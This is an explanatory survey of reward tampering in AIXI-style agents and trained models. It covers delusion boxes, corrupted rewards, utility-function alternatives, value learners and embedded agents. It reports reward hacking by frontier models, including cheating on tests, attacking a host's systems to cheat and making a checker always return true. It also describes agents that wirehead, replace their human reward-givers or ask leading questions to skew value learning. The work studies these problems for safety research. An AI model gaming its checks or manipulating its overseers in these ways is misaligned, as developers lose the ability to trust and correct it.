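The idea that AIXI would take control of its reward is older than either example. *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early version. Ring and Orseau studied the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using a hypothetical device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box, which uses the program to alter the incoming observation. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

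Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan like AIXI but maximise different things. They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems with proofs.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judged by its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
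| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Yes, to produce a sequence it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, they calculate how confident it must be that the box exists. Let $P$ be this probability, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward the agent expects without using the box in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because it gives a reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which assumes a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

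$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work uses the box once $P$ exceeds two thirds. If it expects 0.9, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds about 0.91.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step it takes to succeed. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly, but three faked observations would count as success. Faking has utility $2^{-3}$ if the box exists, and the honest route has utility $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 per cent.

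The prediction-seeking agent prefers the box because it makes prediction errors in a complex world but not on a sequence it has programmed itself. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But even though it avoids the box, a supervisor who wants a clean floor would get little benefit from an agent that wants only to learn.

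The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward without changing its other observations, so it can still see the world and plan. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can overwrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward as long as its program remains intact.

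The arguments assume that the agent can use the box without difficulty and has explored enough to become confident that it exists. They therefore address what an agent would do with control over its inputs, not how hard it would be to get that control. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare the result to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains and neglected to eat. They also report Daniel Dewey's argument that an agent dependent on human users for reward would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. As a remedy, Hibbard proposes defining the agent's utility in terms of its model of the world, an approach the next section discusses.

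### When the observed reward is wrong

Suppose an agent tries to maximise the reward its designers intended but can observe only a reward that may be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked how well such an agent can do in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Another is a real program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored well by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

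If any corruption is possible, no agent can do well in all cases. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 both for baking cakes and for standing in the shower. In one world, cakes are really worth 1 and the shower 0. In another, these values are reversed. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it bakes for $n$ of 100 steps, it earns $n$ in one world and $100-n$ in the other. Compared with a robot that knows the truth, it therefore loses at least 50 in one of them, where the worst possible policy loses 100.

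Everitt and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. Every world is paired with another in which each true reward $r$ is replaced by $1-r$ and the corruption is different, so that the observations are the same. The worst-case loss of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. They note that this is unsurprising, because the observed reward carries no information about the true one if any corruption is possible.

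The problem is easier if the agent can go to any state and stay there, many states have high true rewards, and only a few states are corrupt. Even then, Bayesian agents can fail almost completely. Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. But the true reward there might be 0.1, and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 might have a true reward of 1. The agent would then get 0.9 less at every step than it could have. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true rewards can fail just as badly. Unless its prior is so even that no state stands out, it will also prefer one state, which might be corrupt.

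The problem is partly that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to check a false reading against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider feedback about states the agent is not in. The agent might watch an expert choose where to go, learn from stories, or occasionally receive a careful human evaluation of some situation.

For example, take two states with rewards of 0 or 1, at most one of them corrupt. If an ordinary agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If the agent instead receives a report in each state on the rewards of both, and both reports give 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, those must be the true rewards, because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

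More generally, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. If at most two states can be corrupt, observing from five is enough, because at least three of the five observations are correct. If one of these conditions holds for every state and the world has no traps, the average loss of an agent that maximises true reward goes to zero.

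This result doesn't help AIXI, because AIXI maximises the reward it receives. The robot gets the same number in the shower even if five accurate reports show that the reading there is false. The result also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is. A supervisor who consistently misjudges one kind of situation would give the same wrong report about it everywhere, so a majority vote would also be wrong.

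Everitt and colleagues also suggest that an agent could choose at random among good options instead of seeking the best. If 100 states show a high reward and two of them are corrupt, a random choice lands on a corrupt one only 2 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may head directly for a corrupt one. Random choice works only if genuinely good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

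### Do trained networks want reward?

AIXI is defined to maximise reward, but a neural network trained by reinforcement learning is not, because training uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that such a network will not come to value its reward signal intrinsically and as its main goal. On this view, a reward for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The trained network may then want to pick up rubbish, or may do so out of habit, without caring about the reward itself.

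The Hear This Idea interviewers compared this to dog breeding. If a breeder picks the best-behaved dog from each litter, later generations will behave well, but none of the dogs has to know about the selection or want to be selected.

Cohen gave two replies. The first was that an agent that has to work out its goal in new situations, such as unfamiliar video games, must treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should achieve. Those observations reach it through physical equipment, so it can interfere with them, whether or not anyone calls them reward. For example, a chatbot might treat "perfect, that's great" as its sign of success and could then try to produce those words by other means. The second was that he found it hard to believe that an agent could obtain far more reward than any person could without trying to.

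The interviewers raised human evolution as a counterexample, because natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, but few people aim to do so. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and responds only to what has happened, whereas a training algorithm can simulate situations that have not occurred and correct the network in advance.

Frontier models find ways to score well without doing what their developers intended, which is known as reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects recent cases. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on one set of tasks. The software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at coding problems and judged that 63 per cent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face,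 a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

Telling models not to cheat has often had little effect. In a 2025 METR experiment, a model hacked in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 80 per cent when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95 per cent when the prompt asked it to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more often.

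These cases alone do not refute Turner's claim. A model can copy an answer to pass a test without pursuing the reward signal. It could also have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, because the habit earned reward in training. Some cases come closer to tampering. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that considered making the function that checks its work always return "true", which would interfere with the process that produces the reward. But Anthropic found in 2024 that even a model it had trained on increasingly serious forms of gaming overwrote its own reward function in fewer than one trial in 500.

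Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the program or model that scores its work. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain coding style and that users, the developer or a regulation prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses the style in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points.

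Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while the gap between two other authorities stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Late in training, whether it kept its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early on.

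To check the method, they applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is the strongest evidence so far against a broad reading of Turner's claim. Reinforcement learning made this model more inclined to do what it believed would earn reward, even against the wishes of users and developers. The narrower claim, that networks won't value the signal intrinsically and above all else, remains open. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between seeking the grader's approval for its own sake and seeking it as a means to something else. Their tests also did not offer the model a choice between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task, the kind of choice Turner now considers decisive.

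A commenter in the online discussion *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* suggested a more ordinary explanation for the behaviour, which is that test prompts resemble schoolwork and language models are trained on a great deal of text about pupils who work out what their graders want. Reinforcement learning might then strengthen an idea the model had already learned. Turner argued in 2022 that a network could hardly come to seek reward early in training, before it had a concept of reward, but he has since accepted that language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins.

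Cohen's argument also requires a long horizon, whereas most known hacks are attempts to raise the score on the current task. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most reported reward hacking has been benign and that developers can usually fix it by changing the objective. They argue that this will not last, because a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes in a complex world will tend to cause a catastrophe.

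Developers who try to train the behaviour away have the same problem as someone watching the agent with the box and the camera. While a grader is watching, a model that wants what its developers want can behave identically to one that wants the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour may therefore change only what the model believes the grader rewards, not its motives.

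## Can the reward be replaced by another goal?

AIXI has a reason to tamper with its reward because its goal is to maximize a number it receives. Designers could keep the mixture and the planning but give the agent another goal, such as keeping a floor clean. Whether this change is necessary depends partly on which goals a sum of rewards can already express.

### Which goals fit a sum of rewards?

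Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries whose prizes are finite histories of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

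1. **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of a third lottery doesn't change which is better.
4. **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the experience but not on the two histories.

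The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The fifth lets the utility $u$ of a history break up into rewards:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the first experience, $h$ is the rest of the history, and $r$ is the reward.

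Some goals violate the first four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't represent values that are incomparable or have no common scale. Someone who thinks justice and mercy cannot be ranked, even as equals, violates completeness.

A strict limit can violate independence. Suppose a robot has to deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most one unit of energy on average. Plan A delivers two parcels for one unit, and plan B delivers four for two units, so the robot must choose A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at home. Plan A then averages one parcel for half a unit, and plan B averages two parcels for one unit. Both are within the limit, so the robot should now choose B. No reward function produces this reversal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such limits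 can violate continuity too.

People often violate these axioms in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal can be rational even if those who pursue it behave irrationally.

### Rewards that remember

Suppose a robot should water a plant exactly once. Watering is better than waiting at first, but worse once the robot has watered the plant. This reversal would require γ to be −1, which violates the fifth axiom. A reward that depends only on the latest experience can't express this goal because it gives every watering the same reward.

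*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) gives similar counterexamples in Markov decision processes, such as the goal of taking a different action in each of two states. Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no Markovian reward can express certain goals that involve several objectives or risk aversion. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that even Markovian preferences may require a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

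These results don't settle what AIXI's reward can express, because an environment in AIXI's class can compute the reward from the entire history. Bowling and colleagues allow general environments too, and impose the Markov condition only on the reward. Without that condition, the first four axioms are enough. The reward at each step can simply be the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

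The robot with the plant then receives 1 for the first watering, −1 for the second and 0 for any after that. A risk-averse robot that values the square root of the number of parcels delivered receives 1 for the first parcel, 0.41 for the second and 0.32 for the third. Over a fixed lifetime without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

So AIXI's reward can express a wide range of goals, as long as something keeps track of the history and sends the right number. Bowling and colleagues extend their result to a designer who sees more than the agent does, so the number can reflect dirt that the robot's camera misses. But the agent still pursues the number, which is still the main reason to look for alternatives.

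Most alternatives leave AIXI's planning alone and change what it maximises.

| Design | What the agent maximises | What the designers must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Utility over histories | A score for the whole record of actions and percepts | The score of every possible record |
| Utility over programs | A score for everything that happens inside a simulated world | How to recognise the goal in any program |
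| Model-based utility | A score for the state of a model the agent has learned | A description that picks out the right part of the model |
| Value learner | The average score under several possible utility functions | The candidate functions and what counts as evidence for them |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | What it finds out about its world | Only the prior and the horizon |

### A score for every history

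Heinisch, in *universal agents and utility functions*, an online essay from 2012, replaces the sum of rewards in AIXI's equation with a utility function $u$ over complete histories:

$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} u(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m})\;\xi(e_{1:m} \parallel a_{1:m})$$

If $u$ is the sum of rewards, this agent is AIXI. Heinisch calls the new task strictly harder for the designers, who must know the utility function in advance, whereas a supervisor can judge each case as it arises.

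Heinisch also calls the approach strictly safer, which is less clear. One commenter objected that the agent can use only sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility. If $u$ counts camera images of a clean floor, the agent still has the same reason to tape a photograph to the camera. Because histories include actions, designers could give a low score to any history in which the agent does this. But Alex Mennen warned in a reply posted the same year, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, that the agent would exploit any flaw in such a rule.

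*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, develops the mathematics for agents that never stop. Percepts no longer need to contain a reward, and the utility function scores infinite histories directly. A best policy may then not exist. In one example without discounting, the agent earns $1 - 1/t$ if it first performs a certain act at step $t$, and nothing if it never does.

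| Step at which the agent acts | Utility | Utility with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.00003 |

Without discounting, it is always better to act one step later. Mennen's earlier essay contains almost the same example, in which an agent that keeps aiming for the highest attainable utility waits forever and gets 0. With discounting, the agent acts at step 4.

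Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which is a different condition from the continuity axiom. A utility function is continuous if, for every infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first $n$ steps both approach its own utility as $n$ grows. The utility function in the example is not continuous, because never acting has a utility of 0 but a history that matches it for a million steps can have a utility of almost 1.

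The proof starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the best possible. Since the agent has finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies agree on the first one. Infinitely many of those also agree on what to do after each possible first percept, and so on. These choices define a limiting policy. If the utility function is continuous, the value of this policy is the limit of the others' values, so the policy is optimal. In the example, however, the policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and so on converge to "never act", which is the worst policy.

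Continuity excludes some goals that are easy to state, such as having a lamp that eventually comes on and then stays on forever, because no finite history settles whether the agent has succeeded. As a fallback for utility functions that are not continuous, Mennen suggests choosing a policy at the start that is within a small margin of the limit and then keeping to it. With a margin of 0.01, the agent could plan to act at step 101.

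### Histories that break off

Some programs in the mixture stop making predictions, so the designers also have to decide how to value a history that breaks off. On the death reading described earlier, they assign a utility to every finite history, and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. On the ignorance reading, they assign utilities only to infinite histories, and the agent maximises a Choquet integral, which values a history that breaks off by its worst possible continuation.

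The death reading is more general than the Choquet integral because the designers can give each finite history any score. The two give the same values if each finite history gets the same score as its worst continuation, but the designers could even score dying after three steps higher than everything that could have followed.

The Choquet integral makes the value easier to approximate. Suppose a calculation has shown that the interaction reaches step 3 but not yet whether it continues, and that the possible continuations have utilities from 0.2 to 0.9. The Choquet integral counts this history as 0.2, the lowest of these. If more percepts arrive, the estimate stays the same or rises, so a program can approximate the value from below, provided the utility function and the environment can also be approximated from below. Under the death reading, the designers might have given a utility of 0.6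 to a history that ends at step 3. The estimate would then start at 0.6 and could fall to 0.2 if the history continued.

This does not directly make AIXI itself easier to approximate, because the known method needs only estimates that converge, whether from above or below. Wyeth and Hutter add that approximation from below can help prove that AIXI-tl, Hutter's computable variant, converges to AIXI.

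### Can the goal be about the outside world?

In 2012, two people debated online whether an advanced AI could work as a tool that finds good plans and explains them to people. One used AIXI's equations to make the proposal precise. The other objected that these equations cannot represent a goal about the outside world. Designers can make AIXI maximise any function of its sense data, because they know what the programs in its mixture output. But these programs share no description of the world, so designers don't know what anything inside them represents.

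As a test case, the critic proposed specifying an agent with unlimited computing power that tries to produce gliders in a very simple universe, such as the Game of Life. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, and gliders are small patterns that move across the grid. The specification could not say in advance how the agent's programs represent the grid. The critic said that nobody knew how to write such a specification.

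The proposer replied that ordinary software handles similar problems. Google Maps has limited inputs and doesn't think like a person, yet it makes useful predictions about real journeys. The critic answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a general intelligence. A more specific difference is that its programmers decided in advance that its data would describe roads and places. A universal agent considers every possible description, so its designers can't identify which part of a description represents a road.

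Mennen's answer is to let the utility function examine the programs. A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in a simulated world, including events the agent never observes. Mennen therefore moves the utility inside AIXI's sum over programs:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m})\;2^{-\ell(q)}$$

For example, suppose two equally long programs fit everything the cleaning robot has seen, but the floor behind the cabinet is clean in one and dirty in the other. The expected utility stays at 0.5 if the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor to its camera, but rises to 1 if it moves the cabinet and cleans behind it. A robot that maximises the cleanliness of its camera images could achieve its goal with the photograph alone.

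A later online essay (2013) proved that a utility function over histories can produce the same choices. This function assigns each history the average of the programs' utilities, weighted by how probable each program is after that history. In the example, the history with the photograph gets 0.5, because taping up a photograph is no evidence that the floor is clean. So a function of actions and percepts can represent a goal about the outside world. But to write it down, the designers first need a utility function for every program, and the critic argued that nobody knows how to write those. The averaging also makes the function harder to compute, since in general it can no longer be approximated from below.

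The 2013 essay also argues that an agent with a well-specified utility function would not use a delusion box. Its proof assumes that the designers have already solved most of the problem by identifying the worlds in which the box works and assigning no value to using it there.

Another objection, from a discussion of Mennen's proposal, is that the real world may be at least as complex as the agent. If so, none of the agent's programs simulates it correctly. The agent uses experience to select programs that predict percepts well, but such a program can still be wrong about the floor behind the cabinet, so its utility may have little to do with the real floor.

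### Finding the goal in a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, avoids having to score every program. The agent first learns a single model of its world, and its utility function then refers to the contents of that model. After history $h$, the model $\lambda(h)$ is the program that explains the history best:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of program $q$. The model may have hidden states $z$ that the agent cannot observe, so the utility of a history is an average over them:

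$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\;u_{\lambda(h)}(h, z)$$

The designers don't know in advance what the agent's model will look like, so they give the agent descriptions to match against it. In one of Hibbard's examples, the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent might receive his name, address and photographs, and would have to find the part of its model that fits them. Until step $M$, the agent follows a separate training goal that makes it learn the model.

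Hibbard shows how this can remove the incentive to use a delusion box. In the main example, the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches a hidden variable. It can infer the variable from its observations, which it can also overwrite. Overwriting them doesn't increase its utility, because utility depends on the hidden variable in the model, and it makes the agent's later guesses less accurate. In a simplified version, a hidden switch flips with probability 0.01 at each step. An agent that last saw the switch 10 steps ago guesses its position correctly with probability 0.91. After 100 steps without looking, this falls to 0.57.

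Hibbard acknowledges that examples like this don't prove that a broad class of agents is safe from self-delusion. The incentive to keep observing also depends on chance events in the world. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations to make predictions, so it places no extra value on them.

Matching descriptions to things in the model is harder than these examples suggest. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this exist and notes that a description may match nothing in the model, or more than one thing. For instance, a photograph of John Smith fits both the person and his image on a screen. If the agent's goal refers to the image, the agent again has a reason to tamper with what it sees.

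Hibbard's method also requires some prior knowledge of the world. He replies that rewards do too, because a signal that accurately guides the agent's actions already contains a lot of knowledge about the environment.

### Learning which utility function is right

Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that doesn't know its utility function at the start. As Muehlhauser and Hibbard explain, its designers only have to say what counts as evidence about the preferences it should satisfy. This "value learner" chooses the action with the highest value of

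$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}\,a_k) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\,u(h)$$

where $h$ ranges over the complete histories that may follow from the current history $h_{<k}$ and the action $a_k$. The inner sum judges each of these futures by the utility functions that would seem right if that future came about.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that delivers a sandwich either to a customer's home or to their workplace. The drone assigns probability 0.6 to the customer wanting it at home and 0.4 to the customer wanting it at work. Delivery to the right place is worth 1 at home and 0.5 at work, because the sandwich gets cold on the way to work, and delivery to the wrong place is worth 0. If the drone flies straight home, its expected utility is 0.6. If it asks first, it always delivers to the right place, so its expected utility is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$.

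But the drone may also be able to ask a leading question to which customers always answer "home". If its evidence rule treats every answer as true, this question gives an expected utility of 1, and the drone asks it. If the rule accounts for the fact that customers would say "home" whatever they wanted, the answer leaves the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. The leading question then has an expected utility of only 0.6, so the drone asks the honest one.

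Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies how agents that are still learning their values might manipulate that learning. He reports a full solution for agents that hold probabilities over utility functions, but says no general agents with the required features are known yet. The designers must still supply a rule that correctly handles leading questions and every subtler way of influencing the evidence.

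A simpler way to leave the goal open is to show the current utility function on a screen. Heinisch compares three agents of this kind. The first maximises the goal currently on the screen as if it would never change, so it may make plans that it later abandons. The second judges everything by the goal that will be on the screen at the end, so it has a reason to get an easy goal displayed. The third, which Heinisch preferred, adds up the utility at each step, using the goal on the screen at that step. A commenter pointed out that this agent would also try to get easy goals displayed, and Heinisch agreed that it would sometimes accept such a change.

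*Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* keeps the reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. It restricts which actions the agent may take in order to remove the incentive to tamper with this evidence. The restriction is defined only in terms of the agent's beliefs, so the designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering, but they rely on those beliefs to distinguish real evidence from evidence the agent has manufactured.

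### Curiosity as the only goal

Knowledge-seeking agents avoid the problem of describing what people want because their only goal is to learn. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents such an agent as fully autonomous because it needs no teacher. The original version scores only the history at the end of its horizon, with $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the history's prior probability. In a deterministic world, an improbable history is one that has ruled out many candidate worlds.

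In the L and R example, with weights of 0.8 for world A and 0.2 for world B, the result of action L is the same in both worlds. Playing only L therefore gives a utility of −1. Playing R leaves only A, with probability 0.8, or only B, with probability 0.2, so its expected utility is

$$-(0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2) = -0.68$$

The agent therefore plays R, even if its horizon is a single step.

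Later versions measure learning in bits. The entropy-seeking agent receives $-\log_2 \xi(e \mid ha)$ for each percept, which is high when the percept is surprising. The information-seeking agent receives the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal with respect to their own goals, not reward, in all deterministic computable environments.

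*AIXIjs* (2017) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* both note that the two agents behave differently in a random world. Suppose L now shows the result of a fair coin toss, while R still reveals whether the world is A or B. Each toss is worth one bit to the entropy-seeking agent, so ten tosses are worth 10 bits. Playing R once reveals only 0.72 bits, so R followed by nine tosses is worth 9.72 bits. The entropy-seeking agent therefore watches the coin forever and never finds out which world it is in. The information-seeking agent plays R because the tosses are worth nothing to it.

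In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do. They also show that the information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

An agent that seeks only information is still of little use to a supervisor who wants a clean floor, but a reward-maximising agent can use its policy to explore. Aslanides and colleagues explain that BayesExp follows the information-seeking agent's policy during bursts of exploration.

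## Does the ideal hold for an agent that is part of its world?

The agents described so far differ in what they maximise, but all of them act on their world from outside, exchanging only actions and percepts with it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. A real machine would be more like a character in the game. Heat could damage its memory, people could read its program, and an anvil could smash it. An agent that stands outside its world is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, and one that is part of its world is called embedded.

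Two features of AIXI's definition make it Cartesian. Its candidate programs receive the agent's actions as input, so none of them has to model how those actions are produced. AIXI is also too hard to compute to be part of any environment it considers. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can produce successive guesses guaranteed to converge to AIXI's exact choices, although a program can do so for actions within a small margin of the best. AIXI-tl, the computable variant, has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it considers programs of up to 20 bits that run for up to 1,000 steps, it needs about a billion steps itself, so none of those programs can run for as long as it does.

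AIXI is still Bayes-optimal in such a world, because Bayes-optimality is defined only relative to its prior. But the proof that its predictions converge no longer applies, because the proof requires the true environment to be in AIXI's class of environments.

### A game against an exact copy

In 2003 Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that people could easily solve some physically possible problems that AIXI could not solve even in principle. To make the challenge fair by the theory's own standard, he measured success by total reward. His example was a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The human player would have to be a simulated person, because nobody can copy a living one exactly.

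Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Two copies in the same state with the same inputs make the same choice, so both get 0.6 or both get 0.2. A person who realises this will cooperate. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI-tl can't reason this way, because it can't simulate itself and has no concept of a copy of itself. If it treats the other player's move as independent of its own, it will calculate that defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

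However, AIXI can get this right without the concept of a copy. Its class contains a very short program, the mirror program, in which the other player always makes the same move as the agent. Let $p$ be the probability AIXI gives this program, and suppose it otherwise expects the other player to cooperate half the time. Then

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.3 + 0.3p \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 0.6 - 0.4p$$

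so it cooperates if $p$ is above about 0.43. If the copies play only once, $p$ depends on the prior and on whatever the agent has learned before the game.

If the two copies of AIXI play repeatedly, each can test whether the other player is the mirror program. Suppose both have always defected, and each gives probability 0.1 to the mirror program and 0.9 to an opponent that always defects. With $m$ rounds left, a copy that keeps defecting earns $0.2m$. If it instead cooperates once, and continues only if the other player cooperates too, it earns $0.24m - 0.18$ on average, which is more if at least five rounds are left. Both copies run this test in the same round, see each other cooperate, and continue to cooperate.

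The mirror program is wrong about the cause, since neither move produces the other, but it predicts every move correctly. This works only while the copies receive the same inputs. If they are in different rooms, their moves can diverge, and each then has to predict an agent it cannot represent exactly. Yudkowsky's challenge is more convincing in such cases, though his argument that AIXI would do worse than people remains informal.

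In a later online discussion, one reader complained that for every game in which recognising a copy helps, there are others in which it makes no difference or hurts. Another replied that the prisoner's dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation and hardly a cherry-picked case.

### Can the agent foresee its own destruction?

Rob Bensinger's essay *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) is a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Its main example is an agent that drops an anvil on the computer it runs on. Xia suggests attaching a scanner that reports the states of the computer's transistors as observations, so the agent can learn how its hardware works. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output but would still assume that its future actions will come from updating on intact memories. In his view, the idea that they depend on a physical object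 that can break "isn't even in its hypothesis space".

AIXI has a reason to avoid the anvil if it gives enough weight to either of two kinds of program in its class. One kind stops producing percepts, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death. The other ignores the agent's actions once the anvil has fallen and produces a reward of 0 from then on.

Bensinger's better argument is that such programs have too little weight, because a program that predicts ordinary percepts and then an end to them is longer than one that predicts ordinary percepts forever. Similarly, he says, someone who has repeatedly been burned and cut while trying to make toast doesn't conclude that the next attempt will end the universe.

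But even a small probability can matter if the agent has a lot to lose. Suppose AIXI expects 0.5 per step for another million steps, and a program in which the anvil ends all reward is 15 bits longer than the leading program. That program has a probability of about 1 in 33,000, so dropping the anvil carries an expected loss of about 15 units of reward. This is enough to deter an agent that would gain little by dropping it. However, in another program of the same length, reward might be 1 per step after the anvil falls, which would cancel the expected loss exactly. The agent's choice then depends on its prior, unless it has evidence about what anvils do to machines like the one it runs on.

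Readers of *The Problem with AIXI* suggested how AIXI could get such evidence. One imagined it running on several machines in different places that share their data. Suppose there are five, each bringing in a reward of 0.2 per step. If accidents destroy three one by one, the total falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4. The simplest rule that fits is 0.2 per surviving machine, which predicts no reward when none is left. Another reader asked how the agent would tell its own machines from helpful allies. The first reader answered that the agent should protect a perfectly obedient ally in the same way.

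A third reader proposed putting several agents in a room with mirrors and letting each receive the others' observations and rewards. If an anvil fell on one and its data turned to garbage, the rest might infer that anvils are bad for them too. Someone had already objected to a simpler version of this idea, arguing that a twin's destruction is just another input to the survivor, whose own percepts continue. That is true, but AIXI can generalise from what it observes. A program with one rule for all the machines may be shorter than one that makes an exception for the machine supplying the agent's own percepts.

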